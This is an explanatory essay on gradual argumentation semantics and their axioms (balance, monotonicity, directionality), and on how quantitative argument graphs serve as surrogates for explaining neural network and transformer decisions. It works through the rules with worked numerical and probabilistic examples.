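# Gradual argumentation semantics as requirements for explaining neural network decisions

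## What is gradual argumentation, and what has it to do with neural networks?

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a graph. The nodes are arguments, the edges show how they affect one another, and a rule determines from the graph how far to accept each one. In Dung's original 1995 version, every edge is an attack, and the rule selects sets of arguments that a person could accept together. Gradual argumentation instead gives each argument a number, and its most common form adds edges of support. These numbers are calculated much like the values inside a neural network, and since 2020 several research groups have used this similarity to explain what networks do.

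### A small argument graph

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to cycle to work. "Cycle today" is the argument at issue. "It will rain this afternoon" attacks it, and "the trains are running late" supports it. A colleague then mentions a newer forecast that predicts the rain will pass to the north. This attacks the rain argument and affects the cycling argument only indirectly.

Ana gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters have any effect. She gives 0.5 to cycling, 0.6 to rain, 0.3 to the trains and 0.4 to the newer forecast. She now has a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, which Potyka (2020) defines in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a function that assigns the base scores. The calculation doesn't use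 the content of the arguments, so the base scores have to come from somewhere else. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) mention search results and user votes as two sources in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*.

A gradual semantics is a rule that turns base scores into final strengths. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple one in its illustrations, which adds the final strengths of an argument's supporters to its base score and subtracts those of its attackers. The newer forecast and the trains have no incoming edges, so they keep 0.4 and 0.3. Rain drops to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Cycling ends at 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, so Ana decides to cycle.

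With plain addition, a few strong supporters can push an argument's strength above 1. Most semantics in the literature avoid this by calculating strength in two steps, a pattern that Mossakowski and Neuhaus call modular. The first step, aggregation, combines the strengths of an argument's parents (its direct attackers and supporters) into one number. The second step, influence, raises the base score if that number is positive and lowers it if the number is negative, while keeping the result within the permitted range.

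DF-QuAD, one of the older semantics of this kind, aggregates by multiplying together (1 − strength) for all attackers, doing the same for all supporters, and subtracting the second product from the first. For rain the result is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so influence takes 40 per cent off the base score and leaves 0.36. For cycling it is 0.64 − 0.70 = −0.06, and the final strength is 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47. If Ana's cut-off is 0.5, she now takes the train. The answer changed only because the rule did, since the graph and the base scores are the same as before.

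Ana's numbers were picked to sit near the cut-off, but the spread between semantics is real. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, take a claim about AI and jobs with base score 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.19 under DF-QuAD. (They print 0.62 for a fourth, the MLP-based semantics, but the formula they give for it yields about 0.35.)

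Researchers compare the many rules by axioms, which are conditions that any sensible rule should meet. The three that matter most here are balance, monotonicity and directionality. Balance means that an argument's strength goes up or down depending on whether its supporters or its attackers are stronger. Monotonicity means that extra support never weakens an argument and extra attack never strengthens it. Directionality means that an argument's strength can depend only on arguments that have a path of edges leading to it.

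Loops make strengths harder to compute. In Potyka's example about a company's shares, "buy" and "sell" attack each other, so neither strength can be computed before the other. The usual remedy is to repeat the update until the strengths stop changing, but in some graphs they never do. Without loops, a single pass from the arguments with no parents up to the final claim is enough.

### From arguments to neurons

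That single pass is also how a feed-forward neural network produces its output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through an activation function. One such function is the logistic function φ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Potyka put the two recipes next to each other:

- neuron: output = φ(bias + Σ weight × input)
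- argument: final strength = φ(ln(β / (1 − β)) + Σ weight × parent's strength), where β is the base score

The weighted sum serves as the aggregation function, and the activation function serves as the influence function. An edge with a positive weight is a support, and one with a negative weight is an attack. Applying φ to the bias gives the base score β.

For example, a neuron with a bias of 0.4 corresponds to an argument with a base score of 0.60. Suppose one input has the value 0.5 and weight 1, and the other has the value 0.9 and weight −2. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, adding the bias gives −0.9, and the output is φ(−0.9), or about 0.29. In argumentation terms, the same computation is a strong attacker outweighing a weaker supporter and lowering the argument's strength from 0.60 to 0.29.

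Other groups draw the graph differently. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, also treat neurons, or groups of neurons, as arguments. In their introductory example, though, the sign of an edge comes from the weight multiplied by the sending neuron's current value, so the same connection can switch between support and attack when the input changes. Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, use whole internal states of a language model as arguments, and say that they mean the word metaphorically. Such an "argument" is a number or a list of numbers, not a reason that someone has stated.

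Potyka claimed only limited benefits for the translation. A network rewritten as an argument graph is as large and dense as before, so it is just as hard to read. It has to be made smaller before it can serve as an explanation.

### Surrogates and two kinds of faithfulness

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a complicated one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models as typical surrogates, which the user reasons with instead of querying the large model. An argument graph can also be a surrogate. *SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) builds one by grouping neurons that behave alike, replacing each group with a single neuron, and translating the smaller network into a QBAF.

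The usual measure of the surrogate's quality is prediction fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the network's. This is easy to check by running both models on the same inputs and comparing the results.

A surrogate model can match a network's decisions almost perfectly and still be wrong about how the network makes them. Suppose a network approves loans by postcode, and a surrogate approves them by income. If well-paid people live in the favoured postcodes, the two will agree on nearly every application. But a rejected applicant who raises her income without moving will be rejected again, because the network uses only her postcode.

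Structural faithfulness also requires the surrogate's inner values and connections to match the network's. In Chen and colleagues' formulation, a conventional surrogate S of a model M needs only S(x) ≈ M(x). A structured surrogate estimates both the model's internal structure and its output, and both estimates should be close to the original. However, their faithfulness experiments measure only how often the surrogate's and the model's final decisions agree, not how closely their structures match.

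Ayoobi and colleagues measure it by adding up, for each input, the squared differences between the value of each original neuron and that of the grouped neuron that replaces it. This improves on comparing only outputs, and the follow-up *ILLC* (2025) aims to improve on this score. But the sum includes only neuron values, so if two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, a surrogate can attach an edge to the wrong one and still reproduce every inner value almost perfectly.

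### The parts of a transformer

Grouping neurons works on small networks, but language models are transformers, a larger and more intricate design. Researchers analyse them in the field of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model adds to. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe two kinds of part, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head gathers information from the current and earlier tokens, using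 weights it calculates anew for each text, and adds the result to the current token's stream. An MLP layer is a small, ordinary feed-forward network that processes one token's vector at a time and adds its result to that token's stream.

A model layer usually contains many heads and one MLP. The hidden state is the state of the residual stream after a layer, and Chen and colleagues use it as an argument. At the end, one more matrix converts the last hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

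Since every part adds to the same stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write a logit as a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original token vector. But transformers rescale the stream before reading from it, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows this normalisation between the last hidden state and the logits. The scaling factor depends on everything in the stream, so the sum holds only if one treats that factor as fixed. One might then read the positive terms as supports for that answer and the negative terms as attacks.

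Researchers often test what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with a neutral or random value and observing what changes. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives a clear example from a transformer that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes. One head gathers information about digits already present in the middle three columns, and appears to lower the logits of moves that would repeat them. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, the logits of those illegal moves rose by 1.43. In a control comparison, they fell by 0.17. So the head weakens illegal moves in the way an attacker weakens an argument.

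Ablation can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes networks with redundant pathways, where other parts compensate for the ablated one and the output barely changes. A null result is then weak evidence that the ablated part had no role in producing the output.

### Three readings of "the explanation satisfies the axioms"

Papers in this area often mention the axioms as a merit. Ayoobi and colleagues note that their semantics satisfies "almost all desiderata", and Chen and colleagues list monotonicity among the benefits of their method. Such claims can mean three different things.

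Such a claim can be about the surrogate's own arithmetic, meaning that the rule that computes final strengths in the argument graph obeys the axioms. This is a theorem about the rule and does not depend on the network. It is also easy to satisfy. Kampik and colleagues report that every modular semantics satisfies directionality, which they call "a very weak assumption", and that most semantics in use satisfy balance, at least in the basic form where equal attackers and supporters cancel out. Under a semantics that satisfies both, even a graph with random edges passes. Both of the merits just quoted are claims of this kind.

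The question can also be about the network's arithmetic, namely whether its own neurons, treated as arguments, behave as the axioms require. Potyka proves that they do, with small exceptions at the extreme base scores, for logistic neurons whose weights are all 1 or −1. Albini and colleagues instead take the strengths from quantities computed on the network and then examine which properties those strengths have. Such results do concern the network, but they may reveal little about what it has learned. Potyka's proof does not assume training, so it also holds for an untrained network of the right form.

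Finally, it can be about what happens when someone intervenes on the network. If the graph has a support edge from A to B, then strengthening the part of the network that A stands for should not weaken the part that B stands for. If no path leads from A to B, changing the first part should not affect the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations in general this way, as surrogates used to answer questions about a system, including what would happen if someone set an internal value to something new. Only an experiment on the network, not a theorem about the semantics, can show whether the surrogate's answers are right. This is also the reading that matters to the loan applicant, who wants to know what would change the decision.

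A toy network shows how the readings differ. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One hidden neuron computes x − y and the other computes y − x. Both replace negative results with 0, and the output neuron adds the two values. Now suppose a surrogate, built around the case where both inputs are 0, reduces this network to two edges, one from x and one from y, each supporting the output.

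The surrogate's arithmetic obeys monotonicity under any standard semantics, and so does each neuron in the network with respect to its direct inputs. But when y is 1, switching x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the "supporter" x acts as an attacker. Keeping the two hidden neurons as separate arguments avoids this problem but makes the graph bigger. Ayoobi and colleagues do much the same in their version of this example.

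## What do balance, monotonicity and directionality require?

An argument a has a base score β(a) and a final strength σ(a). Sup(a) and Att(a) are the lists of its supporters' and attackers' final strengths, repeats included. Balance and monotonicity restrict how σ(a) may depend on β(a), Sup(a) and Att(a). Directionality restricts how far a change may spread through the graph.

Suppose an argument has base score 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6. Under Potyka's logistic rule (the MLP-based semantics), with weight 1 for a support and −1 for an attack, the weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the final strength is φ(0.2), about 0.55. If the attacker's strength rises to 0.8, the sum is 0 and the argument's strength stays at 0.5. Without the attacker, the final strength is φ(0.8), about 0.69.

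DF-QuAD computes (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 and raises the argument's strength a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.60. With the attacker at 0.8 the result is again 0.5, and without the attacker it is 0.90. Both rules change the strength in the same direction each time, but not by the same amount.

### Balance

"The supporters outweigh the attackers" sounds like a comparison of totals. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, define it by pairing instead. One list is at least as strong as another if every member of the second can have its own partner in the first that is at least as strong. It is stronger if this works in that direction only. Balance then has three parts:

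- if Sup(a) and Att(a) contain the same strengths, σ(a) = β(a)
- if Sup(a) is stronger than Att(a), σ(a) > β(a)
- if Att(a) is stronger than Sup(a), σ(a) < β(a)

Pairing leaves many cases undecided. Suppose an argument has one attacker with strength 0.9 and two supporters with strength 0.5. The supporters can't cover the attacker, because neither reaches 0.9, and the attacker can't cover the supporters, because there is only one of it, so balance puts no condition on the result. Two balanced rules can therefore move the argument in opposite directions. The logistic rule raises it from 0.5 to 0.525, since 0.5 + 0.5 is more than 0.9, while DF-QuAD lowers it to 0.425.

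Baroni and colleagues also define strict balance, under which an argument may end above its base score only if its supporters are stronger in the pairing sense, and below it only if its attackers are. When neither side is stronger in that sense, the argument must keep its base score. Neither the logistic rule nor DF-QuAD meets this requirement, so neither is strictly balanced.

The definition also leaves open whether a parent with strength 0 counts as a parent and whether the inequalities are strict. The second choice explains an apparent contradiction in the literature about whether DF-QuAD is balanced. When an argument has an attacker with strength 1 and supporters with strengths 1 and 0.7, DF-QuAD returns the base score, although the supporters are stronger. This violates balance if the inequalities are strict (> and <), but it is allowed if they are non-strict (≥ and ≤), and DF-QuAD is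 then balanced, as *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) reports.

Balance excludes some published rules, including QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, which scores attackers and supporters separately and averages the two results. In *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018) apply QuAD to an argument with attackers at 0.8 and 0.9 and a single supporter at 0.8. The attackers outweigh the supporter, so balance requires the argument's score to fall below its base score. It falls from 0.7 to 0.48, but rises to 0.42 when the base score is 0.2.

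### Monotonicity

Monotonicity compares two arguments, a and b, in the same graph:

- if β(a) = β(b), and the two arguments have equal lists of supporters and equal lists of attackers, σ(a) = σ(b)
- if β(a) ≤ β(b), Sup(b) is at least as strong as Sup(a), and Att(a) is at least as strong as Att(b), then σ(a) ≤ σ(b)

The strict version also requires that any real advantage for b give it a higher strength. DF-QuAD satisfies the plain version but not the strict one.

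This axiom excludes some rules too. Munro, Bloch and Lesot (2026), in *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, illustrate their approach with a rule that multiplies the attackers' strengths together. In their example the topic has base score 0.5, supporters at 0.8 and 0.2, and attackers at 0.9 and 0.1, and it ends at 0.73. Take away the weak attacker and the same formula gives only 0.53. An extra attack has strengthened its target, which monotonicity forbids. (They think a foolish attack sometimes should backfire, which is an objection to the axiom itself.)

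The definition compares two arguments in the same graph, whereas the usual gloss, "extra support never weakens an argument", compares one argument before and after a change. The gloss follows from the definition if we treat the old and new versions of the graph as unconnected parts of a single graph, and assume that unconnected parts don't affect each other and that the new edge into a doesn't change the strengths of a's other parents. In a graph without loops, directionality guarantees the last assumption.

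The other parents matter more than the gloss suggests. In Ana's example, we can add the argument "it is a public holiday". It supports cycling, because the roads will be quiet, but it attacks "the trains will be packed", which also supports cycling. Under DF-QuAD, with base scores of 0.5 for cycling and 0.9 for the packed trains, cycling has strength 0.95 when the holiday argument has strength 0. Raising the holiday argument to 0.5 lowers the packed trains to 0.45 and cycling to 0.86. Cycling becomes weaker although one of its supporters became stronger, but this does not violate monotonicity, because the other supporter became weaker at the same time. Strengthening one argument while letting all the others change therefore does not test monotonicity as defined.

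### Twenty-nine properties from two

Baroni and colleagues arrived at balance and monotonicity by collecting 29 properties from earlier papers, many of them near-duplicates. For example, one paper on graphs with only attacks required an argument without attackers to keep its base score, and another on graphs with only supports required the same of an argument without supporters. They merged similar properties into 11 group properties and showed that balance and monotonicity, in suitable versions, imply all 11.

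An argument with an attacker and no supporters must end below its base score, because its non-empty list of attackers is stronger than its empty list of supporters and the third part of balance applies. An argument with one more attacker than an otherwise identical one must end lower, because the longer list is stronger and strict monotonicity applies. The group properties that follow from balance do not imply balance, because a rule could meet all of them and still move an argument away from its base score when its attackers and supporters match exactly. *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2019) makes the same case at greater length.

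Directionality is not among the 29 properties, and it does not follow from the two principles.

### Directionality

When an edge from b to c is added to a graph and the arguments and base scores stay the same, directionality requires every argument to keep its strength, except c and those that a path from c reaches. In Ana's graph, a new attack on "cycle today" may change the decision but not the strength of the rain argument.

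Balance and monotonicity can't guarantee this, because each applies within one graph at a time. Suppose we divide every weighted sum in the logistic rule by the largest number of parents that any argument in the graph has. Within any one graph, the modified rule is balanced and monotonic. If the largest number is 2, the argument with the supporter at 0.8 and the attacker at 0.6 has strength φ(0.1), or 0.525. If another argument, with no path to this one, then gains parents until it has four, the strength falls to φ(0.05), or 0.512.

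Amgoud and Ben-Naim discuss one such rule, a semantics whose damping factor must exceed the largest number of incoming edges in the graph. They object that this factor changes from one graph to the next. But even a rule that treats every attack as a support satisfies directionality.

Directionality is useful for explanation because it helps determine which arguments can be left out. Amgoud (2025), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Argumentation Semantics*, shows that directionality and independence (an argument's strength is unaffected by arguments not connected to it) together imply locality. Under locality, an argument's strength depends only on the argument itself and those with a path to it, so a complete explanation needs to list only these arguments and their base scores.

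### The longer list

Most later papers check semantics against twelve axioms by Amgoud and Ben-Naim, to which Potyka added duality and open-mindedness. In the table, "stronger" is used in the pairing sense, and parents of strength 0 are ignored.

| Axiom | Condition | Falls under |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Renaming the arguments changes no strengths | neither |
| Independence | Adding an unconnected graph changes no strengths | neither |
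| Directionality | A new edge into c changes only c and arguments that a path from c reaches | neither |
| Equivalence | If a and b have equal base scores, Sup and Att, then σ(a) = σ(b) | monotonicity |
| Stability | If a has no parents, σ(a) = β(a) | balance |
| Neutrality | Adding a parent of strength 0 changes nothing | monotonicity |
| Monotony | If β(a) = β(b), b has all of a's attackers and a has all of b's supporters, then σ(a) ≥ σ(b) | monotonicity |
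| Reinforcement | If a and b differ only in that a has a weaker attacker or a stronger supporter, then σ(a) ≥ σ(b) | monotonicity |
| Resilience | If 0 < β(a) < 1, then 0 < σ(a) < 1 | neither |
| Franklin | Adding an attacker and a supporter of equal strength leaves σ(a) unchanged | overlaps with balance |
| Weakening | If β(a) > 0 and Att(a) is stronger than Sup(a), then σ(a) < β(a) | balance |
| Strengthening | If β(a) < 1 and Sup(a) is stronger than Att(a), then σ(a) > β(a) | balance |
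| Duality | If β(a) = 0.5 + ε, β(b) = 0.5 − ε, Sup(a) = Att(b) and Att(a) = Sup(b), then σ(a) − β(a) = β(b) − σ(b) | neither |
| Open-mindedness | Enough new attackers of strength 1 bring σ(a) as close to 0 as one likes, and enough such supporters bring it as close to 1 | neither |

Monotony and reinforcement also have strict versions, in which a real difference between the parents must produce a difference in strength, except that extra attack need not lower a strength already at 0 and extra support need not raise one already at 1. Franklin has a looser version, in which the added pair may lower the argument's strength but not raise it.

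Some principles on the list follow from others. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that monotony follows from independence, directionality, stability, neutrality and reinforcement. They also prove that the strict form of Franklin, together with independence, directionality and stability, implies the first part of balance. The converse fails because balance covers only the case where *all* attackers and supporters match, while Franklin also requires a matching pair to cancel out when other parents are present.

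### How four semantics score

Three of the four semantics that Potyka compares start from the same sum, α, which is the total strength of the supporters minus that of the attackers. DF-QuAD uses π, the product of (1 − strength) over the attackers minus the same product over the supporters. With β for β(a), the rules are:

- MLP-based: σ = φ(ln(β / (1 − β)) + α)
- Euler-based: σ = 1 − (1 − β²) / (1 + β·e^α)
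- quadratic energy: with h = α² / (1 + α²), σ = β + (1 − β)·h if α is positive, and β − β·h otherwise
- DF-QuAD: σ = β + (1 − β)·π if π is positive, and β + β·π otherwise

For a base score of 0.5 they give these final strengths:

| Parents | MLP-based | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supporter 0.8, attacker 0.6 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.534 | 0.519 |
| supporter 0.8, attacker 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
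| supporter 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.900 | 0.645 | 0.695 |
| supporters 0.5 and 0.5, attacker 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.517 | 0.505 |

Potyka compares the four semantics against the fourteen axioms, with the following results. "Mostly" means that the semantics satisfies the axiom when base scores of 0 and 1 are excluded.

| Axiom | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | Quadratic energy | MLP-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
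| Anonymity, independence, directionality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equivalence, stability, neutrality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotony and reinforcement, with strict versions | mostly | yes | yes | yes |
| Resilience | mostly | yes | yes | yes |
| Weakening, strengthening | mostly | yes | yes | yes |
| Franklin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Duality | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Open-mindedness | no | no | yes | mostly |

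DF-QuAD violates several properties because it multiplies one factor per parent, separately for attackers and supporters. A parent of strength 1 contributes a factor of 0, which makes the whole product for its side 0. If an attacker and a supporter both have strength 1, both products are 0 and the argument returns to its base score, whatever other parents it has. An argument with base score 0.5 and one supporter at 1 would stay at 0.5 even with a thousand attackers at 1. This breaks weakening and the strict versions of monotony and reinforcement. DF-QuAD also breaks resilience, because a single attacker at 1 reduces an argument with no supporters to 0.

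The same thousand attackers explain the flat "no" for open-mindedness, since the test for that axiom itself adds parents of strength 1. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) counts DF-QuAD as open-minded because its earlier definition requires only that the influence function can approach 0 and 1, regardless of how the existing parents may affect the aggregate.

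Under the Euler-based semantics, the final strength never drops below β², however negative α becomes, so an argument that starts at 0.5 can't fall below 0.25. This lower limit violates open-mindedness. There is no comparable upper limit, and this asymmetry violates duality. For example, starting from 0.5, a lone supporter at 0.8 adds 0.145, while a lone attacker at 0.8 subtracts only 0.112.

Two entries in the table are too generous. Under both the Euler-based and the MLP-based semantics, an argument with a base score of exactly 0 or 1 always keeps that score as its final strength. Alfano and colleagues give the example of an argument at 1 that stays at 1 when another argument at 1 attacks it. Weakening forbids this, so both entries should read "mostly". This matters little in practice, since 0.99 can replace 1.

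The other error concerns Franklin, which DF-QuAD does not satisfy. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.6 has a strength of 0.20. Adding an attacker and a supporter, both of strength 0.5, raises it to 0.35. Franklin requires the added pair to cancel out, and even its looser version forbids the rise. Amgoud and Ben-Naim make the same mistake in their own table.

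### Many rules pass

Of the four, only quadratic energy passes all fourteen axioms without exceptions, but the axioms don't single it out. Multiplying α by any fixed positive number k before applying the rest of the formula changes neither the sign of a sum nor the order of two sums, and all fourteen axioms still hold. For an argument at 0.5 with one supporter at 0.8, the final strength is 0.503 when k is 0.1, 0.695 when k is 1, and 0.992 when k is 10. *Extending Modular Semantics* includes such a factor as a setting for how close final strengths should stay to base scores.

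Other rules differ by more than rescaling. Alfano and colleagues object that quadratic energy depends only on the difference between the total strengths of attackers and supporters, so two attackers against no supporters count the same as 102 against 100. Their modified version also depends on how large the two totals are. They show that both versions satisfy all twelve axioms they check. Yet for an argument with base score 1, seven attackers and five supporters, all at strength 1, the original gives a final strength of 0.2 and one variant of the modified rule gives 0.9.

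The paper's twelve axioms leave out resilience and Franklin, which the modified rule is designed to violate. The results in such a table also depend on which version of each axiom is used. The paper's table marks DF-QuAD as failing monotony, but DF-QuAD fails only the strict version. The paper's second new semantics, which cuts strengths off at 0 and 1, fails the strict version too. For example, under that semantics, an argument that starts at 0.5 and has three supporters at 1 has strength 1, and adding an attacker at 0.5 doesn't change it.

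Balance and monotonicity alone rule out even fewer evaluation methods. Baroni and colleagues check ten methods, and all ten satisfy some version of both. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) generalises modular semantics to score assumptions, and the resulting rules satisfy adapted versions of properties such as balance. Mossakowski and Neuhaus do find two aggregation functions that fail a form of monotonicity when a graph has both attacks and supports, but those functions were designed for graphs with only one kind of edge.

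An axiom about the size of effects would narrow the choice of rule further. Amgoud and Ben-Naim add one, called inertia, in their 2018 paper. It allows one new supporter to close at most half of the remaining gap to 1. DF-QuAD violates it in the third row of the first comparison above, where one supporter raises the argument from 0.5 to 0.9. Their own semantics satisfies it by using 2^α where the Euler-based formula has e^α. With e, a supporter at 1 can close up to 63 per cent of the gap. Any base between 1 and 2 would also satisfy inertia, so even this axiom leaves infinitely many rules.

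Amgoud's theorems show why this keeps happening, at least for graphs with only attacks. The central theorem states that a semantics satisfies equivalence exactly when it consists of an aggregation function followed by an influence function. Taken literally, the theorem also needs independence, because a semantics that divides by the largest number of parents in the graph treats like arguments alike within each graph, yet no single pair of functions reproduces it. Further axioms then become conditions on the shape of the two functions, and many different curves meet those conditions. Resilience, for instance, holds exactly when the influence function never turns a positive base score into 0.

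Amgoud nevertheless argues that the axioms are the most effective way to explain the logic of a semantics, "or, more broadly, any AI model". In the opening example, they can explain why removing the attacker at 0.6 did not lower the argument's strength, but they can't explain why the strength became 0.69 rather than 0.90, because some rules that satisfy the axioms give 0.69 and others give 0.90.

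## Are these axioms good rules for weighing evidence?

Whether extra support can weaken an argument depends on what the arguments are, what their strength measures, and whether the supporters are independent of one another. Much of the axioms' appeal rests on the seemingly commonsense idea that extra support never does.

### What are the nodes?

In *Philosophical Reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken (2021) objects that we can't judge a principle for gradual semantics without first saying what the nodes stand for. In Dung's original theory, a node is an inference, with premises, a conclusion and a step between them. In many recent papers, a node is a single statement that can be true or false, and readers often have to work this out from the examples. If nodes are statements, "we should buy an SUV" and "SUVs are safe, and we care about safety" are two nodes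 joined by a support edge. If nodes are inferences, the two sentences form one node, with the second as the premises and the first as the conclusion.

Monotonicity looks reasonable for statements, because a supporter is then a reason to believe the statement. Prakken accepts that it makes sense to weigh such reasons against the attackers, as the weakening, strengthening and Franklin axioms do. For inferences, "support" can mean several things. One argument may support another by being part of it, as an early step is part of a proof. Adding supporters then only adds steps that an opponent can attack.

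An argument may also support another argument's premise. In Prakken's example, John argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker and Quakers usually are. Mary adds that Nixon regularly attended a Quaker church. This helps John's argument if the audience doubted that Nixon was a Quaker, but adds nothing if they already accepted it. The graph is the same in both cases, so strict monotonicity requires John's argument to get stronger even when Mary has added nothing.

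Whether the axioms are good rules also depends on which kind of strength the numbers measure. Prakken separates how well premises support a conclusion, how well the conclusion holds up among all the relevant arguments, how well someone has defended it in a discussion, and how persuasive it is. A speaker who raises an objection and answers it at once may persuade more people than one who never mentions it. But the objection counts as an attacker, and under most gradual semantics an attacker still lowers an argument's strength somewhat after it has been answered. The speaker's argument can therefore become more persuasive while its computed strength goes down.

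Prakken acknowledges that some authors do fix an interpretation. Baroni, Rago, Toni and others have presented their decision-support models as versions of IBIS, a 1970 scheme for recording debates about design problems, in which the nodes are options and the reasons for and against them. Rago et al. (2025) work with graphs in which each node has its own premise and claim. In one node, rising CO2 emissions and rising temperatures together support the claim that humans cause climate change. This answers the objection for those papers, but it doesn't help much with a graph whose nodes are neurons or hidden states, since these are not reasons that anyone has put forward.

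In *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Prakken recommends testing an abstract theory by instantiating it with a more concrete theory that people have good independent grounds to accept. Dung did this with existing logics for reasoning with exceptions. For numerical strengths, the obvious candidate is probability theory. The setting is about as favourable to the axioms as possible if nodes are statements, the final strength of a node is the probability that its statement is true, and edges carry evidence.

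### The logistic rule adds log-odds

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Potyka's logistic rule, rearranged, has the same form:

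- Bayes: ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln(likelihood ratio)
- logistic rule: ln(σ / (1 − σ)) = ln(β / (1 − β)) + Σ weight × parent's strength

The base score corresponds to the prior probability, the final strength to the posterior, and each edge's contribution to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Evidence is a supporter if its likelihood ratio is above 1 and an attacker if it is below 1.

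Multiplying the separate ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known whether the claim is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of another. Under that assumption, the axioms match the multiplication rule well. A supporter with ratio 4 and an attacker with ratio 1/4 cancel out, as balance and Franklin require, and each further piece of favourable evidence raises the claim's probability, as strict monotonicity requires.

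When an argument has only supporters, DF-QuAD also has a probabilistic reading. It computes 1 − (1 − β) × the product of (1 − strength) over the supporters, which is the probability that at least one of several independent causes succeeds. This reading also requires independence, though of a different kind.

The comparison with Bayes' rule counts against some of the stricter axioms. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and has two supporters, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and one attacker with a ratio of 1/5. The posterior odds are 9 to 5, so the probability rises to 0.64. Strict balance would keep it at 0.5, because neither side is stronger in the pairing sense. Inertia allows one supporter to close at most half of the gap to 1. When the odds start even, this rules out any single piece of evidence with a ratio above 3, such as a good fingerprint match.

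For the logistic rule to match Bayes' rule, a parent's strength of 0 must also mean "no information" rather than "false". Suppose a witness would report seeing Tom at the bar with probability 0.8 if he was there and 0.2 if he was not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the edge needs a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. If the report has strength 0, the logistic rule leaves the claim's strength unchanged. But if the witness was asked and did *not* report seeing Tom, Bayes' rule divides the odds that he was there by 4.

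The rule also goes wrong when the parent's strength is 0.5. It doubles the odds, which moves the claim from 0.5 to 0.67. If 0.5 meant an even chance that the witness made the report, the correct probability would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is no change. So the parent's strength works as a fraction of the full weight of evidence, while the claim's final strength is a probability. In a graph with several layers, the same number has to be both, so the Bayesian reading fits only a single layer of evidence under one claim.

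The problem with directionality is different and depends on how the edges are drawn. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each have an independent 20 per cent chance of having wet the lawn, and nothing else could have. Seeing that the lawn is wet raises the probability of rain to 56 per cent, and then learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it back to 20 per cent. If edges run from causes to effects, no path leads from the sprinkler to the rain, so directionality forbids the drop. Drawing edges from evidence to conclusions avoids this problem, because "the sprinkler was on" can then attack "it rained".

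### Two witnesses

Suppose the odds that Tom was there are even, and then two such witnesses both report seeing him. If their reports are conditionally independent, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Now suppose the second witness saw nothing and repeated the first one's story. Her report was bound to agree with his whether or not Tom was there, so its likelihood ratio, given his report, is 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

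Strict monotonicity is wrong here because it requires the second supporter to raise the claim's strength. The usual summary of the weaker version, that extra support never *lowers* a claim's strength, holds because the strength stays at 0.80. But equivalence, the other part of the definition, fails. If the honest pair of witnesses supports one claim and the copying pair supports another, with equal base scores and all four reports at full strength, equivalence requires both claims to have the same final strength. The correct values are 0.94 for the honest pair's claim and 0.80 for the copying pair's.

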